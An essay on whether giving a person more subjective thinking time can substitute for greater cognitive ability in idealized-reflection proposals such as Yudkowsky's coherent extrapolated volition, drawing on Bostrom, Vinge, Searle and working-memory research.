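# Whether extra thinking time can substitute for greater cognitive ability in idealized reflection

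## What does it mean to give a person's reflection more time or more ability?

Value idealization means defining what a person values by what she would want under better conditions for thinking, such as having the relevant facts or more time to reflect. Ideal observer theories are one precedent in ethics. They explain words such as "good" and "right" through the judgments of an imaginary observer who knows all the non-moral facts, reasons clearly and is impartial. More recently, some researchers have applied value idealization to AI safety. Nobody has managed to write down a complete list of human values, and a powerful AI system that followed an incomplete list might do serious damage. These researchers propose that the system instead work out what people would want after ideal reflection, and act on that.

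Ideal reflection would improve on everyday thinking, but it is harder to say what it consists of. It could mean giving an ordinary person a vast amount of time to think, or giving her a better mind. If extra time can achieve whatever greater ability can, the choice hardly matters. If it can't, the two idealized versions of her might end up wanting different things, and an AI meant to serve "what she would want on reflection" would need a way to choose between them.

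### Fred and the diamond

The best-known AI proposal of this kind comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It starts with Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky thinks that someone who knows this and gives Fred box A anyway has not really helped him, because Fred will be disappointed and will predictably wish he had picked the other box. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, since Fred would have picked box B if he had known where the diamond was.

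The Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that most people would say "Fred wants box B" without noticing that they had idealized him. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Instead of a single fact, Fred would need several whole disciplines, new skills, and answers to moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky adds that he would also need to "perhaps become smarter." Even if Fred successfully absorbed a crash course, it would take years before he could write the code, and the different people he might become in that time would probably write different AIs.

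Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should start from the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind. In what he admits are poetic terms, he describes this as our wish "if we knew more, thought faster," and "were more the people we wished we were, had grown up farther together." Further clauses restrict the AI to wishes that it can predict and on which people's idealized selves broadly agree, and let people's own wishes govern how the extrapolation is done.

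The diamond case illustrates knowing more. Being more the person one wishes to be addresses a different sort of mistake. Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is a hatred he disapproves of. Without the hatred, the plan would horrify him. Growing up farther together means that the idealized people talk to one another as they develop, since a person who made all her decisions alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what she values. The remaining condition, "thought faster," is harder to define.

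### What "thought faster" covers

Yudkowsky illustrates the clause with an example in which only a person's thinking time changes. Someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. If she spent an extra week on the problem, she would predictably see, and prefer, a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

Yudkowsky then says that he will "arbitrarily declare" that thinking faster also covers thinking smarter, including straightforward changes to a person's existing thought processes that use more computing power or more neurons. Adding neurons is a different kind of change from adding a week, because it would give the banana-hunter a brain she has never had, while she could have had the extra week anyway with the brain she was born with.

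In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) also takes the clause to mean that we were smarter *and* had thought things through more. That is a fair reading of the essay, but either condition could hold without the other. For example, a person could think things through for a thousand years without getting any smarter.

I suspect most readers miss the difference between more time and more ability because "more computing power" seems to describe both. Suppose a computer simulates a particular person's brain, and somebody doubles the hardware. The extra power could run the same simulation twice as fast, run a second copy alongside the first, or simulate a larger brain. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws part of this distinction for AI systems, between using more computation to speed up a sequence of steps (depth) and using it to run more steps in parallel (breadth). Only the speedup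 simply gives one thinker more *subjective time*, which is time counted by her own mental steps rather than by a clock.

Whether speed alone makes anyone more intelligent is debatable. Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), asks this about two programs that give the same outputs for the same inputs, one faster than the other. When a program must react to a changing world, extra speed plausibly adds to its intelligence, because it can reason more before it must act. But if a person's reflection has no deadline, a faster version of her would go through the same thoughts and reach the same conclusion, only sooner by the outside clock.

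### How far from the present self?

Yudkowsky recognized that a smarter self might become a stranger, and he uses the term "distance" to measure this. Distance combines how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person's present self with how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. At short distance, she would readily agree with the wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, she would need a long education and a lot of argument before the wish seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, she would find it "not outrageous or annoying, but blankly incomprehensible." The greater the distance, the more cautious CEV is supposed to be about acting on the wish.

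Yudkowsky calls his measure of distance ad hoc, and he expected to replace it, so it would be unfair to rely on it too heavily. It also depends on what people are used to. He puts Fred's imagined regret over Steve at medium distance, but suspects that people who routinely modified themselves would consider the distance short, much like that of the regret over the wrong box.

The distance between a person's present and idealized selves measures how well the present self could follow the idealized one, not whether time or ability produced the difference. Twenty years of study could carry the hunter-gatherer very far from his old opinions without any increase in his cognitive ability. A slightly brighter Fred might spot the teddy-bear trick at once, yet the distance would be small because he could explain it to the original Fred in a minute.

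The far end of the scale is also unclear. At medium distance, education closes the gap, and education is mostly a matter of time. Long distance might be the same except that it requires much more study, or it might involve wishes that no amount of study could explain to the person because of the kind of mind she has. Yudkowsky's definitions fit either possibility.

### Speed and quality

Bostrom has clearer terms for the two changes, although he introduces them to classify machines, not to idealize people. A *speed superintelligence* can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster," where "much" means several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual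 work in one working day.

Bostrom defines a *quality superintelligence* as one that is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter." He concedes that this is murky, since nobody has experience of minds above the human range, so he argues from minds that lack some human abilities. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their heads than people do, but they have no complex language and very little abstract reasoning. Chimpanzees remain far behind people even after intensive training by human instructors. People with congenital amusia cannot recognize or hum a simple tune but are normal in most other respects. Bostrom infers that many human talents depend on specialized circuitry, and that a mind with no more computing power than a human brain could have talents that no human has.

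That last point matters for interpreting "thought faster," because it means that a mind can be better without being bigger. But the animal comparison doesn't settle what a patient human could do. Unlike a chimpanzee, a human can take notes, follow a written proof and teach herself algebra, and this might put her above some threshold where extra time can substitute for greater ability.

Speed and quality of thought can also vary separately. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy (2018) want to limit an AI system to human level for safety. They point out that restricting its hardware may not be enough, because a system could run at human speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent.

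Speed is easier to quantify than quality of intelligence. The host of a reading group on Bostrom's book observes in *Superintelligence 5* that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet about ten times faster, but it isn't obvious what multiplying someone's quality of intelligence by ten would mean.

A person's reflection can be idealized in two ways. *Speed-only idealization* gives her more subjective time but leaves her cognitive abilities as they are. *Quality-enhanced idealization* also improves abilities such as working memory, abstraction or the capacity to form new concepts. If she is to think for a million years, speed-only idealization must also assume that she stays rested and healthy throughout, because brains tire after a few hours' work and, as Bostrom notes, start to decay permanently after some decades of subjective time.

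### What stays unchanged?

Anyone who thinks hard for a week changes a little. She learns some things, drops a few beliefs, and perhaps picks up a trick that will help next time. Extra time would be useless to her if none of that could happen, so calling her "unchanged" has to mean that her capacities stay the same while the contents of her mind change. How much that rules out depends on the resources she has to think with, which gives three versions of the question.

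**(a) She has only her own brain and time.** Everything she works out has to stay in her head. Her biological limits stay the same, including how much she can keep in mind at once, how well she abstracts, and how much she can store. Her storage is large but finite. Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain holds about a billion bits. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, counting one bit per synapse, estimate a theoretical capacity of between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ bits. Both figures are rough, and the first is for what a brain holds while the second is for what it could hold. On either figure, someone who keeps learning for long enough will eventually have to lose old material to make room for new.

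**(b) She also has notes, books and ordinary calculation.** Her brain has the same capacities as before, but she no longer has to keep everything in her head. "Ordinary calculation" means using pencil and paper or a pocket calculator for procedures she could carry out herself, not using a machine that comes up with ideas for her. A library greatly increases what she can look up, but she still has to understand it with the same brain. Trazzi and Yampolskiy come close to saying that a good library would make her smarter. They count an AI system with permanent access to an offline copy of Wikipedia as qualitatively superintelligent, in the sense that it would have all human knowledge to hand. That use of "superintelligent" seems too broad for present purposes.

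**(c) She can also alter herself or build abler minds.** Only her starting point then stays fixed, meaning the brain, values and judgment with which she makes her first alteration. Given enough time, she may herself turn a speed-only idealization into a quality-enhanced one. Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach applies here. Direct reach covers what a mind can do itself, and indirect reach covers what it can do through the tools and minds it could eventually build.

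CEV seems to include version (c) however one interprets "thought faster," because Bostrom takes "grown up farther together" to cover learning, cognitive enhancement and self-improvement, all under suitable social conditions. On that reading, CEV would include enhancement even without Yudkowsky's stipulation about thinking smarter.

It also means that two people can seem to disagree about what extra time can achieve when they don't. They could both be right if one is thinking of (c) when saying that a person with unlimited time would obviously succeed eventually, and the other is thinking of (a) when saying that she would obviously stay stuck.

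### Three ways to get stuck

If she does get stuck, at least three limits might be responsible, and extra time may not affect them all in the same way.

*Working memory* is the small store in which a person holds and combines items while thinking. Bostrom puts its size at no more than four or five chunks, and Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote the psychologist George Miller's older figure of seven, plus or minus two. A chunk is a learned unit, so the limit applies to the number of chunks, not to how much each contains. A phone number is one chunk for someone who knows it by heart, but several for someone hearing it for the first time.

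It is not clear whether a small working memory makes a person slower or less able. Trazzi and Yampolskiy treat a cap on an AI system's working memory mainly as a way of holding it to a human rate of processing. If they are right, extra time ought to make up for a smaller memory. Bostrom suggests that a larger working memory might let a mind intuitively grasp complex relationships that people handle only clumsily, by plodding calculation. In that case, extra time may not be enough, because a person may calculate the right answer without seeing why it is right. When the question is what to value, seeing why might be what changes her mind.

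*Abstraction* is the ability to recognize a structure that several cases share and to reason about it apart from those cases. It differs from the ability to hold a lot in mind at once. A person could hold two short problems completely in mind and still not notice that they have the same structure. More time may or may not help her see this.

The last limit is her *available concepts*, the ideas she has to think with. Yudkowsky's Fred doesn't know what a solar system is, but somebody could tell him. Bostrom describes a more serious limit, in which "new representational frameworks" may be too deep or too complicated for present-day humans "to discover or use effectively." She might stumble on an undiscovered concept in her ten-thousandth year, or find it in a book, but the book wouldn't help if she were unable to use the concept.

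In practice the three are hard to separate. A new concept can free up working memory by combining a lot of material into a single chunk, but to form the concept she may have to hold all its parts in mind together. The extra resources of version (b) also don't help equally with everything. Paper most obviously relieves working memory, and a library supplies concepts that other people have already found, but it is much less clear how either helps a person who cannot see the pattern. The hardest cases for her would be the kind Bostrom describes, with many interdependent parts and no intermediate steps that anyone could check independently. A patient person ordinarily handles a problem that is too big for her by dividing it into smaller ones, which she can't do with these.

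## Can a patient person carry out any thought that a greater mind can?

Two thought experiments about dogs seem to support opposite answers. In the first, from *Technological Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) imagines speeding up a dog's mind enormously. He asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" and clearly expects the answer to be no. A faster dog would have more dog thoughts, but there is no reason to think that any of them would be about prime numbers.

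Vinge uses the dog to distinguish two kinds of superhuman mind. He imagines a prisoner confined at home by captors who think a million times more slowly than she does. Given some years of her own time, she would almost certainly work out how to escape. Vinge calls this "weak superhumanity" because the prisoner has a fast but otherwise ordinary human mind. He finds it hard to say what "strong superhumanity" would be like, but he thinks it would take more than speed.

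In *Genius dogs*, a mailing list post, Bostrom (1997) thinks that twenty simulated poodles could perform at the level of a genius if they followed the right program. A trainer would first teach each dog to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which Bostrom expects to take a few months. Someone would then copy the dogs' brains into a simulation on a planet-sized computer. There the dogs would run up and down a virtual tape with symbols on it and instructions along one side, so they wouldn't have to remember anything. Each dog would eventually get bored and make mistakes, but they wouldn't all get bored at the same moment, so the system would use the majority's answer and give any dog that disagreed a virtual electric shock.

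Vinge and Bostrom could both be right. Vinge's dog thinks its own thoughts faster, while Bostrom's poodles carry out a program someone else gave them. A person with unlimited time could do either, but the best argument that she could match any greater mind relies on her carrying out a program, as the poodles do.

### A person as a universal computer

The poodles are acting as a *Turing machine*, an imaginary device that the mathematician Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has a tape divided into cells that each hold one symbol, a head that sits over one cell at a time, a fixed number of internal states, and a table of rules. For each combination of state and symbol, the table specifies which symbol to write, which way to move the head, and which state to enter next.

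For example, a very small machine can add one to a number in binary notation. The head starts at the right-hand digit. If the digit is 1, the machine writes 0 and moves left. If it is 0 or blank, the machine writes 1 and stops. The machine turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) in three steps. A child could follow these rules without knowing that the symbols represent a number.

A *universal* Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine with one fixed table of rules. Someone writes a description of the other machine on the tape, and the universal machine works through that description step by step, much as one laptop can run many different programs. Bostrom's argument goes roughly as follows:

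1. With enough scrap paper, time and patience, any person of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine.
2. A Turing machine can compute anything that a mechanical procedure can compute.
3. Whatever a finite superintelligence does, a mechanical procedure could also do.
4. So there is some program that would let a person, if she ran fast enough, do whatever the superintelligence does.

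The claim about ordinary people is the easiest to accept, because looking things up in a table takes very little intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to do it, and conceivably even a gifted and docile chimpanzee could.

The claim about mechanical procedures is Church's thesis, named after the logician Alonzo Church. Nobody can prove it, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea, but all the serious attempts to define the idea precisely have produced the same set of computable functions.

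Bostrom's assumption about the superintelligence is more open to dispute. The mathematician Roger Penrose denies that anyone could program a classical computer to do everything a human mathematician can. If he is right, and a greater mind has more of whatever computers lack, then no amount of pencil work would reproduce its thinking. Bostrom assumes that Penrose is wrong. Bostrom also sets aside supertasks, which would require infinitely many steps in a finite time, and the possibility that the universe doesn't contain enough matter for the scrap paper. Penrose's objection doesn't apply if the greater mind is itself a program on an ordinary digital computer, since a Turing machine can do what such a program does.

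Bostrom concludes that she succeeds "provided she run an appropriate program." He guesses that the program would be short enough to memorize, perhaps a few facts about the layout of a neural network plus a simple learning rule. If it were longer, somebody could write it on the scrap paper for her. The physicist David Deutsch makes the much stronger claim that humans can explain anything that anyone could explain, whereas Bostrom argues only that she could produce the right output.

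### How long would it take?

Suppose the greater mind performs 10¹⁵ basic operations a second, and a person with a pencil performs one. She would need 10¹⁵ seconds, or about 32 million years, to reproduce one second of its thinking. If her idealized reflection lasted a million years, she would reproduce about a thirtieth of a second of that thinking.

These assumptions are optimistic. Bostrom's book gives 10¹⁸ operations a second as a typical estimate for simulating a single human brain. At that rate, she would need 32 billion years to simulate one second of thought, more than twice the age of the universe. One operation a second is also fast for hand calculation, since multiplying two long numbers takes minutes. If the state of the simulated mind came to 10¹⁵ bits and she fitted 10,000 bits on a sheet, she would also need a stack of paper about 10,000 kilometres high.

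Running her faster would not reduce the work. Bostrom thinks a millionfold speedup is physically possible. At that rate, the simulated second would take 32 years by the outside clock, but she would still live through 32 million years.

She will also make mistakes, and one wrong symbol can spoil everything that follows it. Suppose she gets 5% of steps wrong. That comes to 50 trillion errors for each simulated second. Bostrom's remedy for the bored poodles works here as well: she can do each step several times and keep the majority answer. With 21 attempts, the majority is wrong only if at least 11 of the attempts are wrong in the same way. If her errors are independent, the chance of this is at most

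Σ (from k = 11 to 21) C(21, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹

where C(21, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts go wrong. An error rate of one in a billion sounds excellent, but she has a million billion steps to do, so about a million errors would remain in every simulated second. More attempts help a great deal:

| Attempts at each step | Chance that the majority is wrong | Errors left in the simulation | Her time per simulated second |
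|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 50 trillion per simulated second | 32 million years |
| 21 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | about a million per simulated second | 670 million years |
| 41 | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | one every 21 simulated seconds | 1.3 billion years |
| 61 | 2.4 × 10⁻²⁴ | one every 13 simulated years | 1.9 billion years |

Each extra pair of attempts cuts the error rate by a factor of a little more than five, so tripling the work from 21 attempts to 61 takes her from hopeless to quite reliable. The table assumes that she never miscounts the votes. In Bostrom's kennel the computer presumably does the counting, but she would have to count the votes and check the count herself.

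Repetition can't help with a mistake that she makes every time. If she has misunderstood one of the rules, she will misapply it in all 61 attempts, and the vote will give the wrong result. Even if only one step in a trillion depended on that rule, she would still make a thousand errors per simulated second.

The 2014 reading group on Bostrom's book argued about how serious this is. One participant thought the computation could be set up to withstand even consistent failures at particular kinds of task. That seems right if the patient person can do the same step by a second method that doesn't share the mistake, although she would have to think of that method. After emulating a Turing machine for a class, another participant thought even a massive team would struggle. He suggested looking at how well people do double-entry bookkeeping, which is slow and full of errors despite being designed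 to catch them.

In principle, unlimited time overcomes both the length of the calculation and random slips. But simulating a whole mind is a very inefficient way to learn its conclusions. If a conclusion rests on an argument that somebody could write down, the patient person could read the argument instead. A proof that took years to find may take an afternoon to check. The enormous figures apply when she has no such shortcut.

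### Someone has to find the program

Bostrom's condition that she run "an appropriate program" is harder to satisfy than the condition that she be patient. One member of the reading group imagined giving a monkey an absurdly fast universal computer. The monkey knows roughly what it wants, starting with unlimited bananas, but has no idea how to use the computer to get it. He thought he would do better with the computer than the monkey, but his own mental limits would still restrict him, because he would have to decide which algorithm to run for each real problem.

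Speed alone doesn't make a machine intelligent either. Very fast calculators have existed for decades, as Wilks (2019) points out in *Danger Ahead With AI*, and nobody considers them intelligent. By 2014, Bostrom himself was stressing the difference between executing a program and coming up with the ideas in it. He thinks the person with an IQ of 85 who learned to act as a Turing machine would presumably still be unable "for all practical intents and purposes" to develop general relativity independently. But he is assuming finite memory and a reasonable amount of time, so he leaves open what she could do with millions of years.

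If someone gives the patient person the program, she has received more than time. The program contains the greater mind's way of thinking, so giving it to her indirectly supplies the ability that speed-only idealization was supposed to leave out.

She could instead try every possible program in order of length. A program of 1,000 bits is about as long as two lines of text, but there are about 10³⁰¹ programs of that length, and trying them all at one a second would take more than 10²⁹³ years. That wouldn't matter if she had unlimited time. A worse problem is that she has to recognize the right program when she gets to it.

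A patient person can sometimes do this in mathematics. If a theorem has a formal proof, she could list all possible strings of symbols, check each one mechanically, and eventually find the proof without any insight. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a program has reached the right conclusion about what to value. She could keep only the programs that solve hard mathematical problems, but a program that excels at mathematics might still give terrible advice about how to live.

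Her remaining option is to design the program herself, as an AI researcher would. Another participant in the reading group described this as an ordinary design task, in which she would decide what the program is for, set out the possible designs, look for big shortcuts through them, then test and try again. He said that people fail at design over and over but have succeeded often enough to build civilizations. This sounds encouraging for a person with a great deal of time, but it also means that her success depends on her own ability to find shortcuts and notice what is wrong with a design, rather than on her ability to follow a table of rules.

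The reading group also discussed whether a quality superintelligence is anything more than a very fast person, given that a person can in theory compute everything it can. One reply was that steadily speeding up a system reduces the time for every task in proportion, while steadily improving its methods can abruptly reduce the time for certain tasks.

Suppose one method for organizing *n* records takes *n*² steps and another takes *n* log₂ *n*. For a million records, the first method takes a trillion steps and the second about 20 million, so the first would have to run 50,000 times faster to finish in the same time. For a billion records, it would have to run more than 30 million times faster. Because the required speedup keeps growing with the number of records, no fixed speedup is enough for tasks of every size.

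Another participant pointed out that an outside observer might not be able to tell a much faster search from a smarter one, and that extra effort can sometimes substitute for a cleverer method. For example, a clinical trial that researchers adjust as results come in might need fewer patients than a conventional one, but the conventional trial can be just as reliable if it enrolls more patients.

If a person has unlimited time, a slower method is good enough as long as it finishes. The difference in methods matters when her time is very long but finite, or when she has no method that would ever reach the answer.

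### Would she understand the answer?

Suppose someone gives her the right program and she executes it perfectly. *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, by the philosopher John Searle (1980), casts doubt on whether she would understand anything as a result. Searle was attacking the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things. His example was a set of programs by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Human readers infer that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so, and Schank's programs could draw the same sort of inference.

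Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by shape alone. People outside send in a story and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send symbols back. With practice and good enough rules, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger.

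According to what Searle calls the systems reply, the man is just one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and it is the whole system that understands Chinese. Searle responds by having the man memorize everything and do the calculations in his head, outside the room. The man now contains the entire system, and he still doesn't understand Chinese. A defender could say that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle answers that only the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle comes after which.

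Philosophers still disagree about whether Searle has refuted the systems reply. Bostrom observes that Searle was attacking a theory about the nature of minds, not claims about what AI systems could accomplish, so the Chinese room is no objection to the claim that a patient person could produce the right output. The example is most useful for thinking about idealized reflection because Searle and defenders of the systems reply agree that the man in the room doesn't understand the story, and that if anything does, it is something other than him.

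Running a greater mind's program might not count as a way for a person to reflect. Bostrom says that the poodles in his example could simulate the brain of a human genius instead of running a general intelligence algorithm. If the simulated genius decided, after long thought, that music matters more than food, nobody would report this as what poodles want on reflection, because the conclusion would be the genius's even though the poodles did all the work.

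A person is in a better position than a poodle, because she can read the answer once someone translates it. Suppose the answer is that she should give up a project she has cared about all her life. She may have good reason to trust what the greater mind concluded, just as she trusts a calculator whose answers she has often checked. But if she accepts the conclusion without being able to follow the reasons for it, she is deferring to another mind. That might be wise, but she could have done it on the first day if the greater mind had told her the answer.

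A suggestion Bostrom makes in a different context softens the contrast. People have specialized brain circuitry for vision and language but apparently not for formal logic. He speculates that when someone reasons explicitly, her brain may be running something like a slow, clumsy simulation of a general-purpose computer. If so, ordinary careful thought already involves a good deal of rule-following, and it would be odd to say the conclusions aren't the thinker's own.

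Whether a patient person can carry out a greater mind's thought seems to depend on how much she understands along the way. Someone following an argument about promises knows what a promise is, and she can object when a step looks wrong. Someone using long division to share out apples may not know why the method works, but she knows that the answer is a number of apples. Someone simulating a greater mind one symbol at a time understands less than either, and she can object to a step only on the grounds that she copied it wrongly.

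The simulated mind could also try to teach her, perhaps by turning its conclusion into an argument, so that she would understand it herself. This could greatly increase what she learns in the time available, but it works only if she can understand what she is taught.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom's distinction between direct and indirect reach separates what a patient person can do herself from what she can bring about. He applies it to speed superintelligence, quality superintelligence, and *collective superintelligence*, which is a large number of smaller minds that work together so well that they greatly outperform any existing intellect. He concludes that the three have equal *indirect reach*, because any of them could, given time, develop the technology to create the other two. For example, a fast mind could design a better one, and a better mind could build faster hardware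 for itself.

He puts present-day humans in the same class, assuming they will eventually create some form of superintelligence, though they would take longer. An argument that Vinge quotes from the mathematician I. J. Good makes this easier to believe. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a still better machine. To reach the greatest possible mind, a person would therefore only have to design the first such machine, and machines could design the rest.

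*Direct reach* is harder to compare, and Bostrom doubts that there is a definite ranking. Speed helps most with long chains of steps that must happen in order, while a collective does best when it can divide the work or combine many points of view. Quality would be the most capable form, in a sense he admits is vague, because it could solve problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of the other two.

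Bostrom's example is Marcel Proust, who wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of literary hacks could produce anything as good. The example is convincing about large numbers of hacks but less convincing about one hack with a million years, who could keep revising the same book without having to agree with anybody. Bostrom seems to allow for this possibility, because he says that a quality superintelligence, and "perhaps" a speed superintelligence, could solve problems that would defeat any loosely organized collective.

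Equal indirect reach helps the person in version (c) of the question, who may alter herself or build abler minds. If humans can create superintelligence, then with enough time she probably can too, and she will eventually be able to find out whatever a greater mind could have told her. But equal indirect reach means only that she and a greater mind could eventually get the same range of problems solved. It doesn't guarantee that the mind she builds, or her altered self, will care about what she cares about now.

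Equal indirect reach doesn't help her in version (a), because she has only her own brain and isn't allowed to build anything. The universal-computation argument doesn't apply either, because a Turing machine needs a tape that never runs out, which is why Bostrom gives his human computer unlimited scrap paper. On the estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits, she couldn't hold even a thousandth of a mind whose state takes up 10¹² bits. Searle can stipulate that the man memorizes the entire system, but a real person couldn't memorize one that large.

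Version (b) is less clear, because with unlimited paper she could simulate a greater mind by hand. The simulation is a procedure she could carry out herself, which is allowed, but it is also a machine that comes up with ideas for her, which isn't. If the rules permit it, she has built a greater mind on paper, and version (b) becomes a very slow case of version (c). If they don't, she has to do the thinking herself, with notes and a library. Her ability to act as a universal computer doesn't show how far that thinking would take her.

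## Do notes, practice and extra time make up for a small working memory?

A person with notes and a library can store as much as she likes outside her head, but she still has to think with a small working memory. Cowan (2010), in *The Magical Mystery Four*, puts its capacity at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Psychologists have studied how people get around this limit, and a few have compared what people of different ability do with extra time. Most of their experiments last minutes or hours, so they can't show what someone would achieve in a thousand years, but they give some idea of which difficulties more time removes.

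### Relating several things at once

Holding several things in mind is easier than working out how they affect one another. *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) therefore measures mental capacity by relations instead of items. The *relational complexity* of a problem is the number of variables a person has to relate at the same time. "Anna is taller than Ben" relates two variables. An addition such as 2 + 3 = 5 relates three, because changing one of the numbers requires changing at least one of the others.

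Some harder examples come from statistics. Suppose 80% of adults recover from an illness if they take a medicine and 60% recover if they don't, while 50% of children recover either way. The medicine raises adults' recovery rate by 20 percentage points and doesn't change children's, so its effect depends on age. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction and measure it as a difference between differences, here 20 minus 0. If the pattern appears only when people take the medicine with food, the interaction is three-way, and each further variable adds another layer of differences.

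Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked people to interpret graphs of interactions between variables. They chose this task because a person has to consider all the variables together, which makes it hard to break the problem into smaller ones. People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

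Some of the difficulty may come from the amount of material. If each variable has two values, a three-way interaction involves 8 figures and a five-way interaction involves 32. But the participants had the graphs to look at, so forgetting the figures probably wasn't their problem. They had something like a complete set of notes and still couldn't see how the variables interacted.

They did seem to notice that something was wrong. Halford's university reported that people's confidence dropped along with their performance (University of Queensland, 2005). Halford also warned that a worker with too many variables to consider may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. A patient person who notices her confidence falling has a reason to stop and look for another method.

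### Splitting the problem into steps

Suppose five switches control one hall light, and flipping any of them switches the light between on and off. Someone who knows the positions of only four switches can't tell whether the light is on. But if she knows that the light is off when every switch is down, she can start with "off" and go along the row, changing her answer each time she comes to a switch that is up. The answer depends on all five switches, but she never has to keep in mind more than one switch and her answer so far.

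She can deal with a five-way interaction in much the same way. Suppose every variable is a yes-or-no question. She writes down the 32 figures, one for each combination of answers, then adds those with an even number of noes and subtracts the rest. If the total is zero, there is no five-way interaction. In the medicine example, the two questions are whether the patient is an adult and whether the patient took the medicine, and the sum is 80 − 60 − 50 + 50 = 20, as before. With 32 figures the sum takes a few minutes, and she never has to relate more than three numbers at once: her total so far, the next figure and the new total.

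A person who had only been guessing from the graph could therefore get the right answer with a pencil and this recipe. But somebody had to discover that alternating the signs isolates the interaction, and anyone who follows the recipe gets only one number. She may learn from it that the five variables interact without understanding any better how they do. Bostrom's worry about plodding calculation applies to her because she can be right without seeing why.

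### Writing things down

Paper also helps with problems that do divide into steps, because it can hold the result of each step until a person needs it. In Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman (2014) describes an experiment by Kenneth Gilhooly and colleagues on syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. People reasoned better when the premises stayed on a screen than when they only heard them. Kaufman adds that people get much better at reasoning problems after they learn to draw diagrams.

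If notes replaced the missing memory, they should help people with small working memories most. Domnick, Zimmer and colleagues (2017), in *Is the Correlation between Storage Capacity and Matrix Reasoning ...?*, tested this on 84 students at Saarland University. Each puzzle was a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last cell empty, and the patterns followed three rules. One rule might be that the lines in the first two cells of a row add up to the lines in the third. In one version, students could build the missing pattern on the screen piece by piece as they worked out each rule. In the other, they had to solve the whole puzzle in their heads before the grid vanished, then build the answer from memory. Every student did both versions, with different puzzles in each, and had 90 seconds to work out each puzzle.

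Students got about 29 of the 48 rules right when they could record partial answers and about 26 when they couldn't. This is a small effect (*d* = 0.28; psychologists usually count 0.2 as small and 0.5 as medium). The researchers also tested each student's memory by showing four or six objects for half a second and then asking whether one of them had changed. Students who could hold more objects in mind did better on the puzzles, and the correlation was 0.24 whether or not they could record partial answers. Recording partial answers therefore raised scores but didn't help students with small memories more than it helped the others.

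Domnick and colleagues infer that remembering partial answers isn't the main reason a larger memory helps, and suggest that memory may matter earlier, while a person is comparing cells to work out the rule. That would fit the trouble people had with five-way interactions, but this was a pilot study, and three partial answers may not strain memory much. A student with 90 seconds also can't write down every comparison she makes and go back over them the next day, as a patient person with a notepad would.

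### Chunking and the 79 digits

Practice gets round the limit differently, by packing more into each chunk. Miller (1956) called this recoding in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Experts do it routinely. Chase and Ericsson describe telegraphers who could lag 15 to 20 words behind the Morse code they were receiving, and expert mental calculators who could repeat lists of digits two or three times as long as most people can.

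The best-known experiment on this question had one subject. In Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, the psychologist Anders Ericsson recalls that he and Bill Chase recruited Steve Faloon, "about as typical a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate as we could have hoped to find." Faloon listened to random digits and tried to repeat them in order. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) reports that his span rose from 7 digits to 79 over more than 230 hours of practice, matching memory experts with lifelong training.

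Faloon was a keen runner, and he coded the digits mainly as running times. For example, 3, 4, 9 and 2 could become 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast time for a mile. This coding can't be the whole explanation, because 79 digits in groups of three or four still make about 20 groups, far more than anyone's working memory holds. In a later report, Chase and Ericsson propose that skilled people expand their working memory by storing such groups in long-term memory, tagged so that they can retrieve them almost immediately.

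The expansion was narrow, though, because Faloon's span for letters did not rise. His system for digits was very good, but it relied on running times, which have nothing to do with letters. He was also only *repeating* the digits. Being able to recite 79 numbers doesn't enable a person to work out how 79 things, or even five, depend on one another.

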